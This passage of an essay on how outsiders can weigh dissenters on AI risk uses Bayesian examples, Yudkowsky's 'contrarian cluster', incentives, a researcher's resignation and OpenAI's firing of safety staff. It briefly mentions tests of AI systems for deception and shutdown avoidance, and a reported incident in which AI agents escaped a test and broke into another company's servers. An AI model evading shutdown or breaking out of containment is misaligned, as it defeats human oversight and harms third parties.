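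Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because nobody could test it by experiment "given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) recommended the talk and quoted this line without the last four words. Those words matter most ten years later, because researchers now regularly test AI systems for deception and for attempts to avoid shutdown. The tests can't show what a superintelligence would do, but AI risk can now be studied by experiment.

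None of this proves that Cegłowski was wrong about the danger. Several of his doubts, such as whether intelligence is a single quantity that can increase without limit, don't depend on the technology of 2016. He also expected AI to change the economy profoundly, and his warnings about surveillance and the power of technology companies could be true without superintelligence. But a listener in 2016 who judged the argument only by its believers' funny robes would have had no reason to reconsider it when the evidence changed.

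### Three checks for an afternoon

A reader can learn something about a dissenter in a few hours, without settling the dispute, by reading one serious piece by the dissenter and one by a respected opponent.

A layperson can first check whether the dissenter states the opposing view in a form its holders would accept, by comparing the dissenter's summary with what the opponent wrote. Cegłowski does fairly well. He lays out six premises behind Bostrom's argument, including that minds are ordinary matter and that computers can still become much faster, and concedes that most people will find some of them easy to accept. He also admits that his example of a robot that tells jokes until humanity dies laughing is a caricature. Georgia Tech's account of Mueller's work does worse. It says that an AI disregards instructions because they are inconsistent, "not by the machine coming alive", but the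 specialists' argument about self-preservation doesn't require a machine to come alive. The wording may be the press office's, so a fair reader would check Mueller's article before blaming him.

Next, a layperson can check whether the dissenter has said what would change their mind. A good answer names something observable and preferably gives a date. Both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project did this. Cegłowski doesn't, though his remark about current technology implies that experiments would matter. People who predict that AI will kill everyone should also be able to say what they would expect to see beforehand if they were wrong.

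Finally, a layperson can check whether the dissenter answers the best objection, which is close to what Goldman recommends looking for in a debate. It is better to take the objection from the opponent's work, since dissenters prefer to answer weak ones. Cegłowski rejects the idea that a very intelligent machine could have a simple goal such as making paper clips, because he thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motivations. The obvious objection is that complex motivations can be dangerous too, since humans have them and have still driven many other species to extinction. Cegłowski jokes that the machine might write poems about paper clips, but he doesn't answer this objection.

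The same checks apply to specialists, and both sides of a dispute can pass. Suppose 80% of dissenters who are right would pass all three checks, as would 40% of those who are wrong. These figures are guesses, but if they were correct, passing would raise a dissenter's chance of being right from 5% to about 10%, and failing would lower it to less than 2%. A layperson therefore has good reason to keep reading a dissenter who passes, and usually to stop reading one who fails.

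## What a person's other contrarian beliefs reveal

A reader can also judge a dissenter by their beliefs about other subjects. Someone who warns about AI and also thinks that explosives brought down the World Trade Center seems less credible than someone whose other unusual views have held up. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Yudkowsky proposed turning this everyday judgement into a statistical method.

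Yudkowsky starts by guessing that some people are more willing than others to hold unpopular views of any kind, a tendency he calls the c-factor. If he is right, someone who believes the World Trade Center theory is more likely to believe in homeopathy too. He writes that he would be wrong if contrarian beliefs turned out to form separate groups that don't correlate.

He expects a smaller group of contrarians to have reached their views by thinking carefully. His example is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which says that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. One person might accept it after learning the physics and deciding that the rival theories are more complicated. Another might accept it because it would be cool if Jesus were Batman in some other world. The first person's other unusual opinions deserve more attention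 than the second's.

Yudkowsky would find the careful group without examining anyone's reasoning by using anchors, which are controversial questions whose answers are already certain. Pollsters would ask ten thousand members of the intelligentsia about a long list of contrarian claims with the anchors mixed in, then see what the people who got the anchors right thought about the other claims. He also suggests using singular value decomposition, a technique that finds a few underlying patterns in a large table of answers, to see whether one pattern is a "correctness factor". If people who got the anchors right were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, he would look into cold fusion more deeply, but he would not believe in it on that basis alone.

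### A thousand contrarians

Suppose 1,000 contrarians answer the poll and 100 of them are careful. Suppose also that 80% of the careful people and 20% of the others hold a certain anchor belief. Then 80 careful people and 180 others hold it, so selecting only those people raises the careful share from 10% to 31%. If both groups hold a second anchor belief at the same rates, independently of the first, then 64 careful people and 36 others hold both, and the careful share is 64%.

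Now suppose 50% of the careful people and 10% of the others believe in cold fusion. Then 14% of the whole sample believe in it, compared with 36% of those who hold both anchor beliefs. The pollsters can observe this difference without knowing who is careful.

| People selected | Careful | Others | Careful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Hold one good anchor belief | 80 | 180 | 31% |
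| Hold two good, independent ones | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Hold two good ones that overlap | 64 | 108 | 37% |
| Hold one wrongly chosen one | 20 | 720 | 3% |
| Hold one good and one wrongly chosen | 16 | 144 | 10% |

The overlapping anchors are beliefs that tend to go together for reasons unrelated to how carefully people think. In this row, 60% of the careless people who hold the first belief also hold the second, so the second belief adds little evidence about how careful someone is.

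A wrongly chosen anchor does more damage. The pollsters are sure this belief is true, but only 20% of the careful people hold it, compared with 80% of the others. Selecting people who hold it removes most of the careful ones, and adding a good anchor only brings their share back to 10%. The pollsters' one faint clue would be that 160 people hold both beliefs, when chance alone would give about 192. Even that wouldn't tell them which anchor was wrong.

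True anchors can also select the wrong people. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay worried about followers of a pundit who is right on three topics and wrong on two. Suppose 50 of the 900 careless people hold both good anchor beliefs only because an author they admire does. The selected group then has 148 members, and about a third of them have probably also copied that author's opinions on the open questions.

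### Atheism, many worlds and zombies

Yudkowsky could think of only three anchors that he considered "slam-dunks": there is no God, the many-worlds interpretation is correct, and philosophical zombies are impossible. Such zombies would be physically identical to people but have no conscious experience. He was just as sure about natural selection, but thought it was probably the wrong kind of controversy for identifying the careful group.

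Many-worlds is the most disputed of the three. The main interpretations of quantum mechanics make the same predictions, so experiments haven't settled the disagreement among physicists. Supporters such as the physicist David Deutsch compare many-worlds to Copernicus's astronomy, saying that both reach a bigger picture of the universe through simple reasoning about the evidence. Aaronson, a specialist in quantum computing, rejects the comparison in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who had studied the interpretations for years, objected that supporters of many-worlds haven't even agreed on what counts as a world. *A case study in fooling oneself* adds that people who always encounter science, quantum mechanics and many-worlds together may take a while to notice that accepting one doesn't logically require accepting the others. If so, a person's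 belief in many-worlds may partly reflect which books and websites they read.

The question about zombies is less clear than it looks. David Chalmers, the philosopher best known for defending their possibility, doesn't think any exist. He thinks they could have existed if the universe had had different laws. A poll that offered only "yes" or "no" would hide this distinction. (Critics have since used Yudkowsky's confidence about physics and consciousness against him, which a later section takes up.)

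Atheism has a different weakness as an anchor among philosophers because most of them are atheists, as *Is my view contrarian?* points out. If 10% of philosophers are careful, and 80% of the careful ones and 72% of the others are atheists, then learning that a philosopher is an atheist raises the chance that they are careful from 10% to only 11%.

Another problem Yudkowsky saw is that his three anchors have more in common with one another than with a question about diet. In the table's terms, they overlap. He could have added less similar anchors, such as the claim that Rorschach ink-blot tests don't work, but each addition would have made it more likely that one of the anchors was wrong.

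A commenter suggested using predictions as anchors, since everyone can later see which came true. Another replied that the best scorers might just be lucky pessimists. For example, the American who in 2000 best predicted the country's condition in 2008 might have been someone who was sure that Al Gore would wreck it. Pollsters could reduce this problem by choosing predictions on unrelated subjects.

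Yudkowsky had never heard of anyone running the kind of poll he proposed, and there is no sign that anyone has since. The nearest thing for AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, although its participants were not chosen for being contrarians. It found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on predictions that had been resolved and their estimates of extinction risk, which gives neither side of the AI debate a reason to think that the most accurate people agree with it.

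### Spice or meat

The proposal grew out of an argument with Hanson. In *Contrarian Excuses*, he writes that honest contrarians should admit that views like theirs are less accurate on average, and that a neutral outsider should therefore start by doubting them. He says contrarians who want more credence should point to outside indicators, which are signs that people like them tend to be right and which an outsider can check without studying the argument.

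Hanson thinks most contrarians offer excuses instead. Some point out that people laughed at Galileo, which shows only that contrarians are sometimes right. Others list the experts' biases, though contrarians have at least as many. Others boast that they have written far more than their critics, which is usually true because few people bother to write long refutations of views they think are silly.

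The excuse that matters most for AI risk is that few people who study the view closely reject it. Hanson answers that people who find a view implausible rarely study it closely, and that its advocates can always write more and then complain that critics haven't read it. AI-risk specialists do make this kind of complaint about other AI researchers. Field's survey is better evidence than the complaint alone because it tested whether researchers who knew the specialists' ideas were more worried. It found a weak link.

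Yudkowsky was pessimistic about finding good outside indicators and preferred to analyse the arguments themselves. He wrote that "meta", meaning reasoning about who believes what, "should be spice, not meat". He offered the cluster only for cases where analysing the arguments fails.

One indicator did impress him, which was a field ignoring its own carefully gathered data for decades because something else sounds more intuitive. His examples were Robyn Dawes on psychoanalysis, Hanson on medical spending, Gary Taubes on diet and Eric Falkenstein on financial risk. He admitted that he says nothing like this about AI, so it was "not a plea I have use for myself". The outside indicator he trusted most therefore gave his own warnings no extra support.

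The indicator may not be very reliable. According to a commenter, Falkenstein wrote in 2016 that he had become a Christian and did not believe in evolution by natural selection. He would fail Yudkowsky's first anchor and one of the other questions Yudkowsky considered certain, but he could still be right about finance.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree partly about who is judging. Yudkowsky describes how a person who can follow the arguments should decide, while Hanson asks what outsiders with limited time should believe. Most readers of the AI debate are such outsiders.

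### Do fringe beliefs cluster?

Yudkowsky had no experiment to support the c-factor, but psychologists have studied a narrower version of it in conspiracy theory research. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder et al., 2013) compared people's general tendency to suspect conspiracies with their belief in 33 specific theories. The tendency correlated with belief in every one, at 0.50 on average. A systematic review, *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs*, also found support for a wider tendency that includes paranormal beliefs and scientific misconceptions. So Yudkowsky's guess about homeopathy was probably right.

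The tendency has limits. *Do Conspiracy Beliefs Form a Belief System?* (Enders, Uscinski and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 survey of 2,023 Americans about 20 conspiracy theories. Their answers varied along two almost unrelated dimensions, one political and the other associated with traits such as narcissism and acceptance of political violence. Someone who believes that Barack Obama faked his citizenship is more likely to be a Republican, but not especially likely to be antisocial. A second survey, with some different theories, produced the same two dimensions. Yet a general disposition towards conspiracy thinking predicted belief in every group of theories, so the c-factor passes Yudkowsky's own test, although politics also had strong effects.

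According to *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs*, people who suspect a plot to invent climate change are slightly more likely than others to also believe in conspiracies on the opposite side of the issue. The direct link was weak and unstable, and ideology made people less likely to hold both beliefs.

Holding several contrarian beliefs doesn't prove that a person reasons badly. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, argues that psychologists have used correlations between conspiracy beliefs to imply that conspiracy theorists reason badly, which the studies never documented. A person who has read about Watergate, for example, may reasonably think other cover-ups are more likely. Critics who dismiss AI-risk specialists for also holding unusual views, such as on freezing bodies for later revival, need to show that bad reasoning produced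 both views.

*Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* (Robson, Martire and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of Yudkowsky's second idea, that careful contrarians differ from the rest. In the first of its three studies, 247 people rated how far they believed 32 claims about conspiracies. Half described real conspiracies now on the official record, and the other half lacked good evidence. The researchers deliberately recruited many people inclined to believe such claims.

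Belief in the real conspiracies correlated with belief in the unsupported ones at 0.69, which looks a lot like a c-factor. But Robson and colleagues also measured how well each person told the two kinds apart, and the average score was only 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who scored higher also tended to do better on tests of general knowledge, scientific reasoning and resisting tempting wrong answers. Across the research, people who were good at telling the two kinds apart outperformed both those who believed nearly everything and those who rejected nearly everything, and they tended to trust experts more.

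This gives some support to the idea of a careful group, but the relationships are much weaker than in the toy example. The strongest correlation between telling the claims apart and any of the three tests was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. If 60% of careful people and 45% of the others held each anchor belief, two independent anchors would raise the careful share from 10% to only 16%. The real conspiracies were also on the public record, so participants could score well by having read about them. Being right before the evidence is in, as an AI dissenter claims to be, may require other abilities.

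The most useful sign for judging a dissenter is probably how selectively they disagree with experts. If someone rejects the expert view on 70% of subjects, whether or not the experts are right, their rejection of it on AI has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the experts are wrong. If someone else rejects it on 20% of the subjects where the experts are wrong and 5% of those where they are right, the ratio is 4, so their dissent is worth some attention. These percentages are invented, and a reader can only roughly estimate the real ones from a person's past disagreements.

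### Why contrarian views spread

Contrarian beliefs may also cluster because the same people find them entertaining. In *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* (2024), a blogger describes taking several unorthodox views seriously and then abandoning them, including Bryan Caplan's claim that education teaches little of value, Alexey Guzey's that sleep is overrated, and Hanson's that much medicine doesn't improve health. The blogger also once put the odds of a COVID-19 lab leak at 2 to 1 in favour, but came to think a natural origin far more plausible after reading the debate in depth.

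The blogger thinks this happens because attacks on accepted ideas are more fun to read than defences of them. Many people have read Caplan's book against education, but hardly anyone has read the dull literature reviews that find benefits. Readers then overlook the very clever people on the orthodox side who have spent years on the subject, and imagine brilliant rebels arguing with complacent officials.

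One commenter pointed out that contrarians who are right tend to persuade people, so their views stop being contrarian. It was once unorthodox to ignore most small psychology studies, for example, and now it isn't. Counting only the views that are still contrarian makes contrarians look worse than they are. Others thought the blogger had misunderstood Hanson, and that contrarians often exaggerate a correction that is partly right. Another wrote that the contrarians in these circles had been right about AI, cryptocurrency and COVID-19, and that when they are right, "they're right big-time". Someone replied that contrarianism wasn't what made them right. The blogger judged a handful of cases and didn't systematically count how many were right, so the essay is better evidence of why such views spread than of how often they are false.

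Clever people can also share mistakes. In *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism*, Alexander (2010) suggests that they sometimes adopt an opinion because it sets them apart from slightly less clever people. His impression was that scepticism about global warming was more common among atheist, libertarian programmers than among college professors. If he was right, a poll that selected people for believing in atheism and many-worlds might have made climate scepticism seem worth a second look, because it would have included many of those programmers.

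### Setting one consensus against another

Years after *Contrarian Excuses*, Hanson described a way to be a contrarian and still usually be right. The contrarian learns the main agreed results of many fields, looks for places where two fields contradict each other, and sides with the one more likely to be correct. Specialists in each field often know only a newspaper version of the other and don't notice the conflict, or they refuse to accept the other field's authority. Someone who sides with the correct field will therefore look like a contrarian to specialists in the other.

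This sort of dissenter has much better odds. Suppose each agreed result has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. Someone who simply rejects one has a 10% chance of being right. But if two such results really contradict each other, at least one must be false. Each then has about a 47% chance of being true, and there is about a 5% chance that both are false. A dissenter who rejects one of the two therefore starts near even odds and needs only modest evidence to do better.

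Hanson's main evidence that the method works is his own career, including his work on prediction markets and on how far alien civilisations might spread. But nobody can yet check some of those ideas. The method also requires knowing both fields well, since an apparent contradiction may come from misunderstanding one of them.

Even so, it works for some dissent about AI, such as that of an economist who finds a real conflict between the history of earlier technologies and insiders' forecasts of rapid economic change. It helps less with dissent about catastrophe, because no field has an agreed result to compare with another's.

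## Money, status and selection among insiders and dissenters

Goldman lists interests among the things a novice can check about an individual expert. Interests can also explain how a whole profession comes to be wrong, and how someone outside it might know. Yudkowsky develops this idea in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when to trust your own judgement over that of an established institution.

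### Where nobody gains by fixing a mistake

Yudkowsky starts with the stock market. An analyst who finds that a widely traded share is 5% too cheap can profit by buying it, which pushes the price up until the error disappears. Thousands of highly paid people look for such errors and need nobody's permission to correct them. An amateur who thinks Microsoft's share price is obviously wrong should therefore suspect their own reasoning first.

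Yudkowsky once wrote in a draft paper that the Bank of Japan was creating far too little money, and a friend asked how he could claim to know this about a subject outside his expertise. He answers that only the Bank's governors could change the money supply, and they earned no bonus if the economy grew. Investors who saw the mistake couldn't profit from it because share prices already reflected it. An expensive error could therefore last for years even if many people knew about it.

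Aaronson writes in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that contrarians usually fail when they compete with many others for something everyone wants, such as money or fame. They have a better chance where bad incentives stop an institution from adopting a sensible policy, even if its own experts know better. An "inadequate equilibrium" is a bad arrangement that nobody can escape by acting alone. In the book's longest example, babies in American hospitals die or suffer brain damage because they lack an intravenous food with the right mix of fats. Regulators, politicians, voters and journalists all contribute to the failure.

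Less than a month after the friend's question, the Bank of Japan changed its policy. Its new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply under pressure from the new prime minister, Shinzo Abe. Yudkowsky reports that the economy then grew by 2.3% after a period of decline.

One period of growth doesn't prove that the new policy caused it, and the Bank kept missing its 2% inflation target for years. A reader of the book's first chapter also questioned how bad the economy had been before. From 1992 to 2007, Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, compared with 2.0% in the United States, and unemployment never rose above 5.6%.

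Yudkowsky took the criticism from economics bloggers, including Scott Sumner, whose earlier predictions had impressed him, and he later found that Nobel laureates agreed. Another reader argued that Lewis's modesty would have led to the same answer, since someone who distrusted the Bank could have deferred to the economists with good records. This seems right. The case shows that an outsider can sometimes pick the better side in a dispute between experts, which the book says is much easier than making an original contribution to a healthy field.

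Yudkowsky had a personal reason to ask the question. Before 2015, many people were trying to make AI more capable, but almost nobody was trying to make advanced AI safe. He wondered whether he should have concluded that there was no useful safety work to do, since academics would otherwise have been doing it. By the book's reasoning, an empty field is evidence that there is no useful work to do only if researchers would have gained by entering it.

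### A story for every field

One objection to arguments about bad incentives is that people can make them about any field. Climate scientists need grants, doctors sell treatments and historians worry about what colleagues will think. Suppose you could make a plausible argument of this kind about 90% of the fields that are wrong and 80% of those that are right. The argument would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, which would raise a dissenter's chance of being right from 5% to 5.6%.

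A better test is to ask who would gain by exposing the error and whether they have tried. Japan's government wanted growth, and economists outside the Bank of Japan could make their names by criticising it. Both said the Bank's policy was wrong, and the government pressed it to change. If vaccines didn't work, public health systems could save a great deal of money by dropping them, yet they go on buying them. A vaccine sceptic who blames drug companies has to explain this too.

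Aaronson also doubts that incentives explain most institutional failures. About two thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies came down to one person who could have solved the problem without losing anything and chose not to. A commenter on the review complained that Yudkowsky suspects everyone's incentives except his own. Aaronson replied that many people think they alone are honestly seeking the truth, and that a few of them are right on some topics.

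A person can seriously disagree with an institution and still think its experts are usually right. Econlib's *Don't be a contrarian*, written by a blogger who blames the US Federal Reserve's tight money for the 2008 recession, warns against making contrarianism an identity. It argues that a determined person can nearly always find some evidence against what elites believe, but that someone who looks for evidence on both sides will usually find that the elites are correct.

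### Why the first people to be right look odd

People can also stay in a bad arrangement because anyone who leaves on their own would be worse off. Hanson calls this a conformity trap. In *Best Case Contrarians*, he imagines a salmon at the mouth of a river who proposes that everyone mate there instead of making the dangerous swim upstream. The others should be suspicious, since a weak salmon has the most to gain from skipping the test. But a salmon might also propose this because it can judge mates in some other way or sees more clearly how wasteful the swim is. Hanson thinks investors who buy cryptocurrency because other investors do, and academics who use too much mathematics because their field respects it, are in similar traps. Young people are more likely to try to leave such traps because they have invested less in them.

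When an outsider has failed by a profession's standards, the failure alone doesn't show whether they are a poor performer with an excuse or someone who sees that the standards are bad.

An idea can also succeed too late to help the person who was right about it. Reason's *Being Right Too Early Is Not a Good Career Move* quotes Hanson's account of two researchers, one working on an unpopular idea and the other on conventional topics. The conventional researcher gains better publications and contacts. When the idea becomes respectable, funders and journals prefer the conventional researcher, who brings more prestige to the new area, and that advantage grows. Hanson says this happened to some degree to Hugh Everett, who proposed the many-worlds interpretation, to Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, and to himself. So a lack of prestige is weak evidence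 against someone who held an idea early, but it isn't evidence in their favour either, since people who were early and wrong also lack prestige.

Yudkowsky's "status catch-22" describes how the first supporters of a strange but true idea can put others off it. They tend to be the people who care least about fitting in, and they often hold other strange views and sound arrogant, so more careful people stay away to avoid being associated with them. His example was Aaronson, who told him in a recorded conversation that the "air of satisfaction" around the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics made him more uncomfortable than the interpretation itself.

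If Yudkowsky is right, the early supporters of true and false ideas will look much alike, so their manner is almost no evidence of whether an idea is true. One commenter replied that smug contrarians are still probably wrong too often to justify their smugness. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky himself would gain if credentials mattered less.

AI risk fits the pattern closely. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, describes nearly 500 people, many from AI organisations, gathering in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025 for a ceremony about the possible end of humanity, with a choir, readings and lights that went out one by one. Duncan also describes a Harry Potter story that drew recruits to the movement and a splinter group linked to six deaths. Under the catch-22, we would expect the first people to worry about a real danger from AI to be unusual too, although a reader might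 sensibly avoid the people Duncan describes.

### Who gains from which view of AI

| Group | What they can gain | Where it tends to push them |
|---|---|---|
| Industry insiders | Shares, salaries, revenue, light regulation | Faster and more powerful AI, usually with less danger |
| AI-risk specialists | Grants, jobs, standing among friends | More danger, and sooner |
| Writers who warn | Book sales, attention, campaign work | More danger |
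| Writers who debunk | Book sales, subscriptions, invitations | Slower AI and less danger |

Insiders have a financial incentive to predict fast progress, because investors pay more for a company that may soon build superintelligence. Their incentives are more mixed when they talk about danger. Fear can bring regulation, but a company can also use it to advertise how powerful its product is or how careful its staff are.

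Among AI-risk specialists, money may matter less than who joins the field. Imagine that 10,000 people read the case for AI risk and 1,000 find it convincing. If a fifth of the convinced and one in a hundred of the rest then go to work on the problem, 200 of the field's 290 members, or 69%, will be convinced. A survey of specialists would find that most accept the case, although nine in ten of the people who read it did not find it convincing. Selection also affects the companies. People who think AI is mostly hype seldom apply to work there, which raises staff forecasts of progress. People who think AI is too dangerous to build stay away or resign, which makes the remaining staff look less worried.

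A researcher who joins the AI-risk community and later decides that the danger is negligible could lose both a salary and a circle of friends. Duncan describes it as a community whose friendships, marriages and jobs overlap with the organisations that study AI risk. Much of its money comes from one source, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Independent writers have no employer to please, but they do have an audience. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* describes a taste for attacks on accepted ideas, and these writers can make money by satisfying it. A newsletter writer whose subscribers pay to hear that AI is a bubble stands to lose income by reporting that a new model is good. Yudkowsky and Soares would face a similar problem if they decided that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was wrong. A reader can check whether a writer has ever told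 a paying audience something it didn't want to hear.

### Are extinction warnings marketing?

Many critics believe that AI companies promote the fear of extinction to sell their products. Paris Marx, a left-wing technology critic, has called the AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline". According to Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), Marx thinks this storyline exaggerates what the products can do and distracts from their ordinary harms. Politicians on the right, including JD Vance, have made similar arguments.

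Today's leading AI companies didn't invent the warnings about superintelligence, although they could still have made use of them. Yudkowsky was giving such warnings years before any of these companies had a product. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

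If the warnings were good marketing, we would also expect most technology companies to repeat them. By late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Elon Musk was the only current head of a large technology firm who said explicitly that AI could end humanity. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called such fears overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably profited more from AI than any other, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly worried about how lawmakers would react to Musk's warnings, so he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to stop.

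The marketing claim fits OpenAI better. It began as an organisation devoted to safe AI, and fear of what others might build helped it attract staff and donors. As it grew, Altman became more optimistic. In 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay about the coming age of AI didn't mention extinction. A cynic can say he used the fear while it was helpful and then dropped it, but he may have changed his mind. His statements don't show which explanation is right.

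Company leaders have since become more willing to talk about danger. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei all supported ways of "pacing" AI development in September 2026. Their support could be sincere, but limiting everyone's pace can also protect the leading companies.

Wennerberg thinks the specialists mean what they say but have trouble convincing people of it, partly because they are so calm. Most people who put the chance of human extinction next year at 10% or more would be frantic, but safety researchers write careful posts and draw charts. By contrast, nobody doubts the sincerity of the Stop AI protesters, some of whom have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates. Wennerberg also suspects that the specialists get some pleasure from imagining the apocalypse, which might bias them but isn't a reason to think they are lying.

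### What a resignation is worth as evidence

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

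Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, and employees there have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he gave up his shares but kept his equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that competition would force it to cut corners later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but not fake.

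A statement against the speaker's interest is usually stronger evidence than one that serves it. Suppose a manager with shares would call the company's product safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it weren't. The manager's assurance then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. Now suppose a given researcher has a 2% chance of giving up shares to warn the public if the danger is serious, and a 0.5% chance if it isn't. The warning has a ratio of 4, because few people would give up shares to warn of a danger they didn't believe in. If you had put the chance of serious danger at 10%, the warning would raise it to 31%.

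That calculation works only for a researcher you had picked in advance. You heard of Coxon because he resigned. With 5,000 researchers at the leading companies, for example, about 100 would resign this way if the danger were serious and 25 if it weren't. You would almost certainly hear of at least one in either case, so one resignation should hardly change your mind. The share of researchers who resign this way is much more informative.

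In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) makes a further objection about selection. Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long wanted to build AGI himself, says Coxon was already part of the effective altruism movement when he joined the industry. The evidence includes a 2022 scholarship of about $20,000 from Moskovitz's foundation, although Goertzel admits nobody can now check the figure in public records. Coxon has said he wants to do public work on AI's future, so the publicity may help his next career.

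If Goertzel is right, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about what he saw inside the companies, because he might have reached the same view without working there. It is still evidence against the marketing claim, because people don't normally give up shares to raise their value.

Two Anthropic employees supported Coxon without resigning, according to Fortune (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His estimate suits a company with a reputation for worrying about safety, but his statement about the lack of a plan is harder to explain as advertising, and it suggests that senior staff at Anthropic can say alarming things in public.

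### Why a motive never refutes an argument

Within days, many people attributed Coxon's warning to the money behind it. Musk called it a psy-op, and the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for promoting "doom". Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics called these attacks a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

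To find out who was behind the attacks, Johnston then collected over 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of criticism, all of which became more common right after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups that the industry supports. But Johnston found the posts by searching for this kind of criticism, so we can't tell from his figures what share of all critics have such ties. He names several critics who have none, and he acknowledges that the safety movement also has plenty of money.

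Both sides can therefore show that their opponents have paid advocates, but this does not show that those opponents are wrong. If a tobacco company's accountant says that 17 times 23 is 391, the answer is correct no matter who pays the accountant. Yudkowsky's own rule is to show that an idea is false before speculating about why people believe it.

Motives matter when you can't check the argument and have to take someone's word. A strong motive only makes their testimony weaker evidence, so you should keep roughly the opinion you had before. It isn't evidence that the claim is false, whether the speaker is a campaigner paid to call AI dangerous or an investor paid to call it safe.

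### The OpenAI dismissals and the meaning of silence

Insiders' statements are less useful if some insiders are afraid to speak. After leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

The question came up again in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

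Forlini (2026) gives both accounts of the firings in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and he says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked. In a joint letter, the three deny leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

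OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published the details.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, because both the company and the people it dismissed have reputations to protect. Their letter is also weaker as a statement against interest than Coxon's resignation, because they had already lost their jobs when they published it. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, colleagues may become more cautious because they don't know exactly what the three did wrong.

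When employees are afraid to speak up, their silence is weaker evidence that a company is safe. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious safety problem, and that if it does, and employees can speak freely, there is a 50% chance that one of them will reveal it. If nobody says anything, the chance of a problem falls to 11%. If fear cuts the chance of someone speaking to 5%, silence lowers the chance of a problem only to 19%. Outsiders then depend much more on evaluators who have access to the company's systems and don't work for it. The three researchers asked OpenAI to preserve that access, and they feared that it would use their dismissal as a reason to restrict METR's access.

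## How outsiders and lone warners fared in other fields

People mostly remember the dissenters who won, which makes it hard to estimate a base rate for how often dissenters turn out to be right, even in fields like medicine, geology and environmental science, where many cases are now closed. Most educated people have heard of Galileo, but hardly anyone can name a person who sent the Paris Academy of Sciences a method for squaring the circle. The academy received so many of these methods, and so many designs for perpetual motion machines, that in 1775 it decided to stop examining them.

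Suppose 1,000 scientists reject their field's consensus and 20 of them are right. If 15 of those 20 become famous, along with 10 of the 980 who are wrong, then 60% of the famous dissenters are right, compared with 2% of all dissenters. Nobody can estimate the 2% without counting the dissenters who were wrong. A few researchers have tried to count the failures among public alarms, and others have studied how well outsiders solve technical problems.

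### How often alarms are false

In 2013 the European Environment Agency published *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's review of alarms that critics had called false. They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases, most from a handful of authors, and compared each with the conclusions of scientific bodies. Only four met their definition of a false alarm: a feared swine flu epidemic in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease.

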